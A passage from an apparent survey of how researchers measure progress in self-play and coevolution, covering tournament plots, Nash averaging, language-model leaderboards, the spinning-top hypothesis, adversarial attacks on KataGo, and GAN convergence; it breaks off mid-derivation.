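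An agent can also make global progress and still lose to its predecessor. If it gained 0.5 of skill but turned 90 degrees backwards, it would lose by 0.5, and a learner that kept only winners would discard it.

In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, Miconi (2009) compares confusing historical progress with global progress to testing a program on its training data, a familiar mistake in machine learning.

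Researchers also need a rule for combining results. Miconi imagines an agent that beats everybody except one specialist, which beats nobody else. The specialist wins their direct match but has a lower average score. A stricter rule, *Pareto dominance*, ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Few would dispute such a ranking, but the rule often ranks neither agent above the other. In some experiments by Ficici and Pollack, more than 75 percent of the agents explored had no other agent ranked above them.

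The choice of rule also affects how far researchers can trust a record of past games. Ficici showed that if the goal is the highest average score, perfect historical progress can lead away from the best agent. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a champion that loses its place never regains it. This holds only if the learner remembers every opponent it has met and allows random mixtures of strategies.

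One way to enforce historical progress is to make new agents also face a *hall of fame*, a store of past champions. Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots with and without one. Robots trained with a hall of fame did better against their ancestors' opponents, but in some conditions they lost to robots trained without one. Part of the reason may be that the hall of fame changes less as it grows, so training becomes more like training against a fixed set of opponents. After 10 generations the newest champion makes up a tenth of the hall of fame, and after 100 generations a hundredth.

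### Tests against the past

Cliff and Miller proposed the CIAO plot (*current individuals against ancestral opponents*) in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the best agent of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Steady progress should produce a smooth change of shade, with the largest victories over the oldest opponents, while regular cycling should produce diagonal bands.

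A plot of the skill-and-style example would show both the cycle and the decline. Late in the run, an agent beats its ancestors one, four and seven steps back and loses to all the others. Against ancestors ten or more steps back, its loss of skill outweighs any advantage of style.

Real plots are harder to read. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) looked at 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

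To test this interpretation, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations that played rock-paper-scissors. At first, three numbers set how often each player chose each move. The populations cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot showed bands. The researchers then replaced the numbers with small programs that chose a move based on the opponent's earlier moves, so a single mutation could change a player's behaviour completely. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern.

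Finally, Cartlidge and Bullock let players reproduce at random, whatever their scores. Strategies drifted without competitive pressure, yet the plot was tartan again. Tracking each population's strategies did distinguish selection from drift. With selection, one population's move towards rock always led the other to move towards paper, whereas under drift the two populations changed independently. But a researcher has to know which strategies to track, which is much harder when the players are large neural networks.

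The *master tournament*, which Nolfi and Floreano used on their robots, also includes later opponents, so it can show when an agent would have beaten an opponent that its own descendants could not beat. Its drawback is that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved block creatures for 500 generations in Sims's contest over a cube. They tested roughly every tenth champion, which reduced the pairings from 250,000 to 2,500.

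In one run, a champion from about generation 110 beat all 50 sampled opponents, including those that evolved hundreds of generations later. Its own population soon replaced it with a creature that scored better against the current opponent, so the change looked like an improvement. The other population then evolved a counter to the new creature and took the lead.

Stanley and Miikkulainen's *dominance tournament* needs far fewer games. The first champion goes on a list, and a later one joins only if it beats everyone already there. In the skill-and-style example, agent 2 joins by beating agent 1, but no later agent beats both. The list stops growing, which correctly indicates stagnation, although it ranks agent 2 above the more skilful agent 1. If each turn were 5 degrees, however, the list would grow to 33 agents, each less skilful than the one before. The method also tests new champions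 only against those on the list, so an agent that joins may lose to many earlier champions that never did.

### Opponents from outside the run

A simple improvement is to test agents against opponents from other runs. Miconi and Channon took 50 champions from each of four populations, which came from two separate runs, and matched each champion against the 150 from the other three populations. Two champions beat nearly all 150 opponents. Both had also beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, but so had the champion from generation 110, which scored much lower in this cross-test. In the other run, several champions from one population had perfect records within their run, but they did worse in the cross-test than champions from the first run without perfect records.

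This is a better estimate of global progress, but runs that use the same kind of network and training method may produce agents with the same weaknesses, and then no opponent in the test will exploit them.

Fixed reference opponents make results comparable across laboratories and years. The ideal reference is a perfect player, such as MoHex on small Hex boards. Any other reference has a particular style, which can distort the results. If agent 1 were the reference in the example, the four agents would score 0, 0.77, −1.07 and −0.30. These scores suggest a rise, a fall and a partial recovery, although skill fell by the same amount each time. Three equally skilled references, 120 degrees apart in style, would cancel the effect of style and show the decline exactly. In a real game, nobody knows how many references would be enough. A reference also becomes less useful once agents beat it in nearly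 every game, because further improvement barely changes the score.

*Exploitability* removes the need to choose opponents by scoring an agent against the possible opponent most likely to beat it. Suppose that no agent in the example can have a skill above 0. That opponent then has a skill of 0 and a style a quarter turn ahead of its target's. Its log-odds of winning are 1.0 against agent 1 and 1.3 against agent 4, or 73 and 79 percent of games. Exploitability therefore rises by 0.1 at every step, whatever the agents' styles.

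In a small game, a computer can calculate such a measure by working through every possible line of play. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Deviation Ratings* to compare ways of deciding which policies to keep. They started with eight random policies per player, then repeatedly rated them, discarded the worst quarter and added new random ones. At each round they calculated an equilibrium among the current policies. Their measure was the *equilibrium gap*, the total that players could gain by deviating from this equilibrium to any policy in the full game. In a zero-sum game, the gap shrank whether they rated policies by average payoff or by a new game-theoretic method, but in a general-sum game only the new method reduced it. Average payoffs changed in much the same way under both methods, so they would not have revealed the difference.

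Chess and Go are too large for this calculation. Researchers can instead freeze an agent and train a new opponent to beat it, as Savcı did with Animal Shogi and Hex. The opponent's win rate is a lower bound on how often the agent can be beaten, since a better-trained opponent might win more often. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attack may fail just because the attacker learned badly. Comparing two agents fairly therefore requires attackers trained with the same method and budget, preferably several for each agent.

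Low exploitability is also only one form of skill, as random play in rock-paper-scissors illustrates.

### Ratings that allow for cycles

Ordinary Elo ratings can be wrong even about which player is more likely to win. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one with a *value network*, which estimates who is winning, and the other with a *policy network*, which suggests moves.

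| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Multidimensional Elo gives each program an ordinary rating plus a position in a disc game. It has more parameters, so it should fit better, but here it also predicts the right favourite in both matchups that Elo gets wrong.

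Ratings also depend on how many similar opponents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a cycle of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time. All three have the same Elo rating. If somebody adds a copy of C, B gains an easy opponent and A gains a difficult one. Elo ratings fitted to all the pairings then put B about 180 points above A, although neither agent has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that somebody could also manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies.

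The skill-and-style example has the same problem. Agent 4 is in effect a weaker copy of agent 1. Agent 2 beats both, so it has the best average result of the four.

*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, is unaffected by copies. It works as follows:

1. Put the log-odds for every pairing in a matrix.
2. Treat the matrix as a game in which two players each choose an agent.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
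4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

With the extra copy of C, the equilibrium gives A and B a probability of one third each and each copy of C one sixth. Every agent still scores 0.

In the example, Nash averaging gives agents 1, 2 and 3 a score of 0 and agent 4 a score of −0.3. The scores show that agent 4 is a worse version of agent 1, but they don't show the decline from agent 1 to agent 3, because the equilibrium uses all three styles. A score can also jump after a small change in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues add a gradually increasing skill difference to a three-way cycle. The agents remain tied until the difference reaches a threshold, when the equilibrium puts all the probability on one of them.

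The method can also score agents on tasks, with one player choosing an agent and the other choosing a task that makes it do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, counting human players as one agent, on 54 Atari games. The humans tied with the best programs of the time, which suggested that the usual averages gave too much weight to games that suited programs. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may determine the whole result, and that users cannot give more weight to the tasks they care about.

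Nash averaging cannot by itself show progress over time. In a pool of agents that play one another, the strongest always score 0, however good they are. To measure change, a researcher has to compare an earlier population with a later one. In their later paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues define the *relative population performance* of populations $P$ and $Q$ as

$$v(P,Q) = \sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in Q} p_i\,\phi(i,j)\,q_j.$$

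Here one player chooses an agent from $P$ and the other chooses one from $Q$, and $p$ and $q$ are their equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, they all give the same value $v$. In a transitive game, $v$ is the difference between the best ratings in the two populations. Adding agents to a population never lowers its performance.

In the example, let $P$ contain agents 1 to 3 and $Q$ contain agents 4 to 6, which have the same styles but 0.3 less skill. The cyclic parts cancel out, leaving $v(P,Q) = 0.3$. The earlier population is therefore better by 52 Elo points, even though every agent in the later one beat its immediate predecessor.

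The measure does not detect some differences, such as the outer ring's advantage over predictable opponents in the disc game. The result also depends on which agents represent a training method. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train populations, using a game in which players divide coins among several areas. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent, but slightly outperformed two of the population methods when they counted every agent it had produced.

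### Rating language models

The same problem arises with language models on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and compare the answers of two models. The site turns their preferences into Elo ratings. A high rating means a model does well on average over the prompts users happen to submit.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when developers try to maximise such ratings. Each simulated model had a level of competence in several independent skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. Each round added a new model with the improvements that gave it the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in skills that the initial prompts happened to favour.

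The simulated models specialised because prompts for some skills counted more towards the average. If half the weight falls on coding and a tenth on translation, an improvement in coding raises the average five times as much as an equal improvement in translation. The specialisation became stronger when the researchers also added the prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build benchmarks. The models made real progress in one skill, but their ratings exaggerated how widely they had improved.

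Liu and colleagues propose a rating based on a game with three players. The first chooses a model, the second chooses a challenger, and the third chooses a prompt and scores when the prompt separates the two models. A model's rating is what the first player would gain or lose at equilibrium by switching to it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models and 500 real prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini also ranked first under the new method. When they added 250 copies of prompts on which it did badly, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but even 500 copies did not move it from first place at equilibrium. Exact copies are an artificial test, though they found that near-copies changed the ranking only gradually. They also warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers, a bias that protection against repeated prompts does not correct.

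Marris and colleagues developed *deviation ratings*, a way to rate strategies in games with any number of players. The method finds the most stable equilibrium, the one in which players would lose the most by switching to another strategy, and rates each strategy by the result of switching to it. Adding copies or mixtures of existing strategies doesn't change the ratings. On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models from 2024 tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. A model that was clearly best at every task would have come first alone, but each of these was better than the others at some tasks. Claude, for example, did well at generating code and Gemini at summarising.

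A tie like this is more informative than a false ranking, but it makes gradual progress harder to see. A new model could improve on most tasks and still share first place with an older model that is still best at one.

Cycles may also come from the judges rather than the models. Suppose one user ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each user's preferences are consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single judge can produce the same cycle if it compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity and picks whichever wins on two of the three.

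No rating method can identify the source of such a cycle from the votes alone. A researcher could have several judges compare the same answers, or score each criterion separately. If the cycle then disappears, it came from how the judgements were combined. Tasks with checkable answers need no judge, but a fixed set of them may leak into the models' training data.

Another approach uses voting theory. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes systems that treat each task as a voter that ranks all the agents. Some voting rules ignore duplicate candidates, but Liu and colleagues point out that duplicate voters still count, as they should in an election. Someone could therefore influence the result by submitting the same prompt a thousand times.

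### When the word "progress" is justified

To make a convincing claim of progress, researchers have to specify which opponents matter and how to combine the results against them. If the aim is general skill at a game, the later population should beat the earlier one in relative population performance, with each represented by agents from throughout its stage of training. The later population should also do better than the earlier one against agents from independent runs, which neither faced in training. Finally, the later agents should be no easier to exploit than the earlier ones when new attackers are trained against each with equal budgets. The 399-point gain in the skill-and-style example fails all of these tests.

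An outside standard, such as perfect play in Hex or the number of comparisons in a sorting network, is better evidence of absolute progress than any tournament, when one exists. For language models, the closest equivalent is a set of new, checkable problems that covers many skills and that no developer has seen, with the results for each skill reported separately.

The measures can also give conflicting results without any of them being wrong. A poker program might learn to win more from weak players by taking risks that an expert could exploit. It would then do better against weak players and worse against the expert, and no single rating could show both changes.

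## How cyclic real games are, and whether skill escapes the cycles

Real games may differ from the skill-and-style example, in which style mattered as much between two strong agents as between two weak ones. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in the games people enjoy, cycles are common at middling skill and rare among the very best policies. If so, learners that keep improving should eventually escape the cycles.

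### The shape of the hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many policies of that skill beat one another in cycles. It is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

Czarnecki and colleagues base their argument on what keeps people playing a game. Players who practise expect to start beating those who don't, so a good game needs a strong transitive part. It also needs several styles that work about equally well, such as different chess openings, and these may beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve. Policies that lose to everybody are rare, because playing that badly usually takes some effort.

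In chess, Go and other games without chance or hidden information, a perfect player cannot belong to a cycle. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, but a perfect player at least breaks even against any opponent over two games, one from each side. This argument doesn't establish how close to perfect play the cycles reach. Games such as StarCraft, where players cannot see everything, may have no single unbeatable policy.

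### Very long cycles, on paper

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the top is extraordinarily wide. Take any table of wins, draws and losses between numbered policies. Two policies can reproduce the table in actual play as follows:

1. Each opens with moves that encode its own number.
2. Each works out the other's number from those moves and looks up their result in the table.
3. Both play so as to produce that result. The policy that the table lists as the loser loses on purpose.

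This works if either player can still win after they have exchanged their numbers. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send $n$ bits of information and either can still win afterward. Since $n$ bits can distinguish $2^n$ policies, any table of results among $2^n$ policies matches some set of real policies in the game, including a table in which they all form one cycle.

Rock-paper-scissors allows 0 bits, because the first move ends the game. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits. Since $2^{5.58} \approx 47.8$, any 47-by-47 table describes some set of tic-tac-toe policies.

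Czarnecki and colleagues show that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. They split the board's 361 points into two halves of 180 and leave the centre empty. Black fills one half and White the other, so nobody captures anything. The order in which a player fills a half encodes that player's number, and there are $180!$ possible orders, more than $2^{1000}$. When only the centre is left, Black either resigns or takes the centre and wins. In ten minutes of StarCraft, players could send at least 36,000 bits each by choosing between two tiny movements 60 times a second.

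Nobody plays the way these policies do. They use their opening moves to send signals, and many then give up games they could win. A reward for winning gives a learner no incentive to adopt such a policy.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, pointed out in a published review that the same construction works in almost any long sequential game, even one with random outcomes. The long cycles therefore explain little about what makes a game enjoyable, in the reviewer's view. But the reviewer also drew a lesson from the proof, which is that a learner training against a deterministic opponent learns to win only in the positions that opponent's moves lead to, so it may need an enormous store of past opponents to become good in every position.

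Opponents that play every move with some probability would not, in general, remove the problem, because the best response to such an opponent may include a risky move that it seldom punishes but a better opponent always punishes.

### Population size and the way out of a cycle

The hypothesis matters for training because a large enough population can force a learner out of a cycle. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had two extra moves, a bomb that beats everything else and a feather that loses to everything else. The five moves would form three layers, with the bomb at the top, the feather at the bottom, and rock, paper and scissors in between.

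In a *layered game*, every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so any cycle lies within a single layer. In Czarnecki's version, the layers also grow and then shrink from top to bottom. Here they go from 1 policy to 3 and back to 1.

Suppose a learner always switches to the weakest move that beats its latest opponent. Starting from the feather, it switches to rock, then paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and never reaches the bomb. If it must beat its last two opponents, it escapes the cycle once those are rock and paper, because only the bomb beats both.

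Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version for a population of fixed size, in which each new policy must beat every current member and then takes one member's place. The new policy cannot come from a lower layer than the population's best member, because that member would beat it. It can come from the same layer only if it isn't already in the population, because no policy beats itself. A population as large as the layer therefore runs out of new policies from that layer, and the next one must come from a higher layer.

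A learner that starts below the widest layer needs a population with as many members as that layer has policies, while one that starts above it needs only as many as there are policies in the best layer it has reached. This would help explain why programs with a head start, from search or from imitating human games, can do well with simple forms of self-play.

Real games don't divide so neatly, since a generally weaker policy may beat a stronger one. *Nash clustering* relaxes the requirement:

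1. Find the Nash equilibrium over all the policies, choosing among several as in Nash averaging.
2. Put every policy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those policies and repeat with the rest.

In the five-move game, the clusters are the same as the layers. In general, a higher cluster at least breaks even against a lower one in relative population performance, although some of its policies may lose to some policies in the lower one.

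Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains a complete cluster, any policy that beats the whole population must come from a higher cluster. A policy from a lower cluster cannot, because the complete cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against everything below it. At least one member of the cluster therefore does not lose to the lower policy.

Researchers can't use these theorems to determine how many agents to keep, because finding the widest layer in chess or Go would mean working through the entire game. Anyone who could do that could calculate perfect play directly.

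### Tests on nine games

Even tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ deterministic policies that behave differently, so Czarnecki and colleagues had to test samples of policies. They used eight board games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on three-by-three or four-by-four boards. For each board game, they generated 2,000 agents with different search depths and random choices, then removed duplicates, which left about 1,000 on average. They also tested StarCraft II, using 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

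In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels and smaller at the lowest and highest levels. They did not always shrink to a single policy, and on the three-by-three Go board even the strongest agents needed some variety of styles.

The researchers then simulated learning with the tables of results. Each population began with the weakest agents. In each round, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled, while larger ones reached a higher level of skill before cycling there. Above a critical size, populations reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment.

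The same simulation gave different results in games invented by theorists. Populations of every size kept cycling in the disc game, while a single opponent was enough to avoid cycling in a purely Elo-based game.

In Blotto, each player divides 10 units among 5 areas and tries to have more units than the opponent in as many areas as possible. The game's clusters kept growing with skill. An allocation such as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be arranged in 120 ways, and a player who favours any of them becomes predictable, so better play requires mixing more policies. Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card version of poker, showed a similar pattern. People enjoy full-scale poker, so it is unclear which games the hypothesis is meant to cover.

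### What the samples may have built in

The researchers list 2,000 agents for each board game, 900 of them designed to lose. They included these agents to explore the bottom of the spinning top, but another NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody builds such agents in practice. Without them, the top's lower half might not narrow to a point.

The StarCraft sample has a different bias. AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat the earlier ones, which had no chance to learn a defence. The earliest agents therefore lost to nearly every other agent, much as agents trying to lose would. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

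The first reviewer also asked whether a random table of results would produce the same bulge. Czarnecki and colleagues' appendix supports this concern. They built artificial games by drawing each policy's skill from a bell curve and adding random noise to every pairing, and these games also had the spinning-top shape.

The bell curve explains much of this. Among 1,000 such policies, about 200 lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average, while only 17 lie between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above it, so a policy of average skill has far more close rivals to form cycles with. The size of a cluster therefore depends partly on how many policies of that skill the researchers sampled.

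Czarnecki and colleagues made one calculation for tic-tac-toe that avoids sampling. They considered only policies that search a certain number of moves ahead, and the length of the cycles that signalling could produce fell rapidly as the search deepened, because a policy that has found a forced result has less freedom to send signals. But the calculation gives only a minimum length, so longer cycles of another kind could exist. The meta-review for NeurIPS called their paper borderline and accepted it because its new perspective might prompt useful ideas.

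### A billion games of human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* because simple search programs may not play like people. They collected over a billion game records from two online chess sites, Lichess and FICS, and analysed a sample of 120,000 Lichess games from each month.

Nobody can extract a complete policy from a player's games, so Sanjaya and colleagues divided the rating scale into bins and treated each bin as one policy. Each entry in their payoff matrix is the average result between players from two bins, with each side playing both colours. Where they found no games between two bins, they used the result predicted by Elo ratings.

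Cluster sizes and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020 and also on FICS. In a learning simulation like the earlier one, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest bins.

Sanjaya and colleagues note that the size of the largest cluster does not always predict the population required. A population that covers one cluster completely and moves up may not cover the next one.

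Most players also have ratings between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold them back, because a player at this level has to learn to counter many different styles. A simpler explanation for at least part of the clustering is that Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, in the middle of this range.

A more serious problem is that each rating bin averages over many players, so a real cycle between three styles at the same rating would not show up. Chance can also create false cycles between bins. Players rated 10 points apart should split their games 51.4% to 48.6%, so in a sample of 100 games without draws, the weaker side would win more games about a third of the time.

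Few people play at the extremes of the scale, so more of the table there is probably filled with Elo's predictions, which cannot form cycles. The data fit the spinning top, but the peak may appear partly because most of the games were played there.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (*JiangJun*, 2023) applied the method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the same shape. They also report a cycle among three successive versions of a self-play program, with win rates of 62, 54 and 63 percent. Each pair of versions played at least 100 games. If the total was close to 100, the 54 percent result could easily be due to chance, and the cycle may not be real.

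Bertrand and colleagues argue that real-world games are transitive, even though differences in strength do not add up along a chain of players. They break a table of results into disc games and check whether the players in the largest one fit within half of the disc. This test can miss cycles that come from the smaller disc games.

All these studies examine a fixed sample of players. A harder test is to train an attacker against one very strong player. When Li and colleagues trained one against their finished self-play program, the attacker won 26 percent of games.

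### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires being able to run KataGo but not access to the network's weights.

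The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under computer Go rules. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected program.

This adversary places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds and captures the large ring that KataGo's stones form around the group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring of stones, not because of cycles in who beats whom.

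A Go program's *visits* are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary nevertheless loses to amateurs. KataGo, which beats professionals, would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the prediction that games become mostly transitive at high levels of skill.

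People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against several other strong programs.

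### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried training the program against the attack. From December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 percent, started from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but it began winning again after further training. Tseng and colleagues also beat two later versions, each time with a slightly different ring of stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists a 27 percent success rate against the December 2023 version when KataGo uses 65,536 search visits per move.

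The team also found a new weakness that involves no ring. One adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit when the rules would then forbid it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The second defence was a deliberate arms race. For nine rounds, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The defenders generally beat all earlier attackers, and the attackers beat all earlier defenders, so both sides made historical progress instead of going in circles.

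The last defender was still vulnerable. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute and without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits this attacker won only 4 percent, so the arms race gave some protection.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and might therefore misjudge a large ring. They used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts the new program's strength just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, but it lost to the same kind of attack.

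| Program under attack | Visits per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
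| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A network that alternates standard blocks with transformer blocks may be harder to exploit. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), this design reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But KataGo's first defence reduced the original adversary's success rate even further, and a retrained adversary still overcame that defence.

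### Whether Go refutes the hypothesis

The Go results rule out a strictly layered game in which KataGo stands far above amateurs. Members of a cycle must share a layer, so a single layer would have to contain amateurs, an adversary that loses to them, and KataGo, which beats professionals.

The looser hypothesis could still be true, because it places the narrow tip near the equilibrium, and a program that loses 97 percent of its games to a specialist is far from equilibrium. On this reading, KataGo has never reached the tip, and its superhuman results show only that humans are further from it.

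But this defence makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting which programs have escaped the cycles. Researchers normally judge a program's height by its results against ordinary opponents, and by that standard KataGo looked as close to the tip as any public Go program. If the defence is right, such results cannot show that a program has escaped.

The sampled tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. None of the agents in the eight board games had trained to beat a particular strong opponent, and the human chess players were mostly trying to play well against everybody. Czarnecki and colleagues did warn that a learning algorithm told to beat certain opponents may find a very weak policy that happens to beat them, and gave examples from the video games StarCraft and Dota 2.

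*Beyond the Board*, an article about the Go experiments, raises two possible causes of the cycle, the strategic dynamics of the game and training by self-play. The rules of Go do not force this particular cycle, because a program that played like KataGo but defended its rings as well as an amateur would beat both the amateur and the adversary. In this respect, the failure is more like the chess program that has forgotten an opening than like rock-paper-scissors.

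Self-play is a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Leibo and colleagues had expected a learner to correct its faults because its copy would learn to exploit them. But if both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to attack them, and the fault goes uncorrected.

Skill seems to protect a program from opponents who are trying to play well in general. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before they did. Skill offers much less protection against an opponent that trains specifically to beat the program.

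Better defences may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. In their nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

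## Generative adversarial networks: two learners that need not converge

Unlike the attackers and defenders in the Go experiments, who played the same game with different aims, the two learners in a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, have different jobs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a way to train a neural network on a collection of real examples, such as photographs of faces, so that it can produce new ones. The real examples never change during training, so researchers can check whether the contest is producing progress without relying on the learners' scores against each other.

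### The objective and its equilibrium

The *generator* $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The *discriminator* $D$ takes a sample $x$, which may be real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator tries to maximise and the generator to minimise:

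$$\min_G \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real samples, and the second when it rejects generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ describe how common $x$ is among real and generated samples. If an image is three times as common among the real samples, $D^*$ gives it a probability of 3/4. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere, and the objective equals $-\log 4$. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the only solution when the two networks can represent any function.

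They also prove that training reaches the solution if the discriminator becomes optimal before each generator update and each update adjusts the probabilities $p_g$ directly. Real training meets neither condition, because the discriminator gets only a few updates for each generator update (one, in the original experiments) and the generator updates change a network's weights rather than $p_g$ directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence result depends on convexity, which is lost when training adjusts weights.

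Disengagement can also occur. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude samples so confidently that small improvements barely change $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which gives it a much stronger gradient while the discriminator is still ahead.

### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the contest to one parameter per player. In their *Dirac-GAN*, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator gives each point $x$ the score $\psi x$, with a higher score meaning "more likely fake". The objective becomes

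$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\theta\psi) + f(0),$$

and the choice $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN objective. If both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\,f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h\,f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\theta_k.$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator scores everything alike.

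Suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator learns a positive slope, which pushes $\theta$ down towards 0. The slope keeps growing while $\theta$ is positive, so it is steepest when $\theta$ reaches the correct value, 0, and it pushes $\theta$ past it. Once $\theta$ is negative, the slope falls, and after it changes sign it pushes $\theta$ back up.

Near the equilibrium, the matrix of derivatives of the two players' updates describes this motion:

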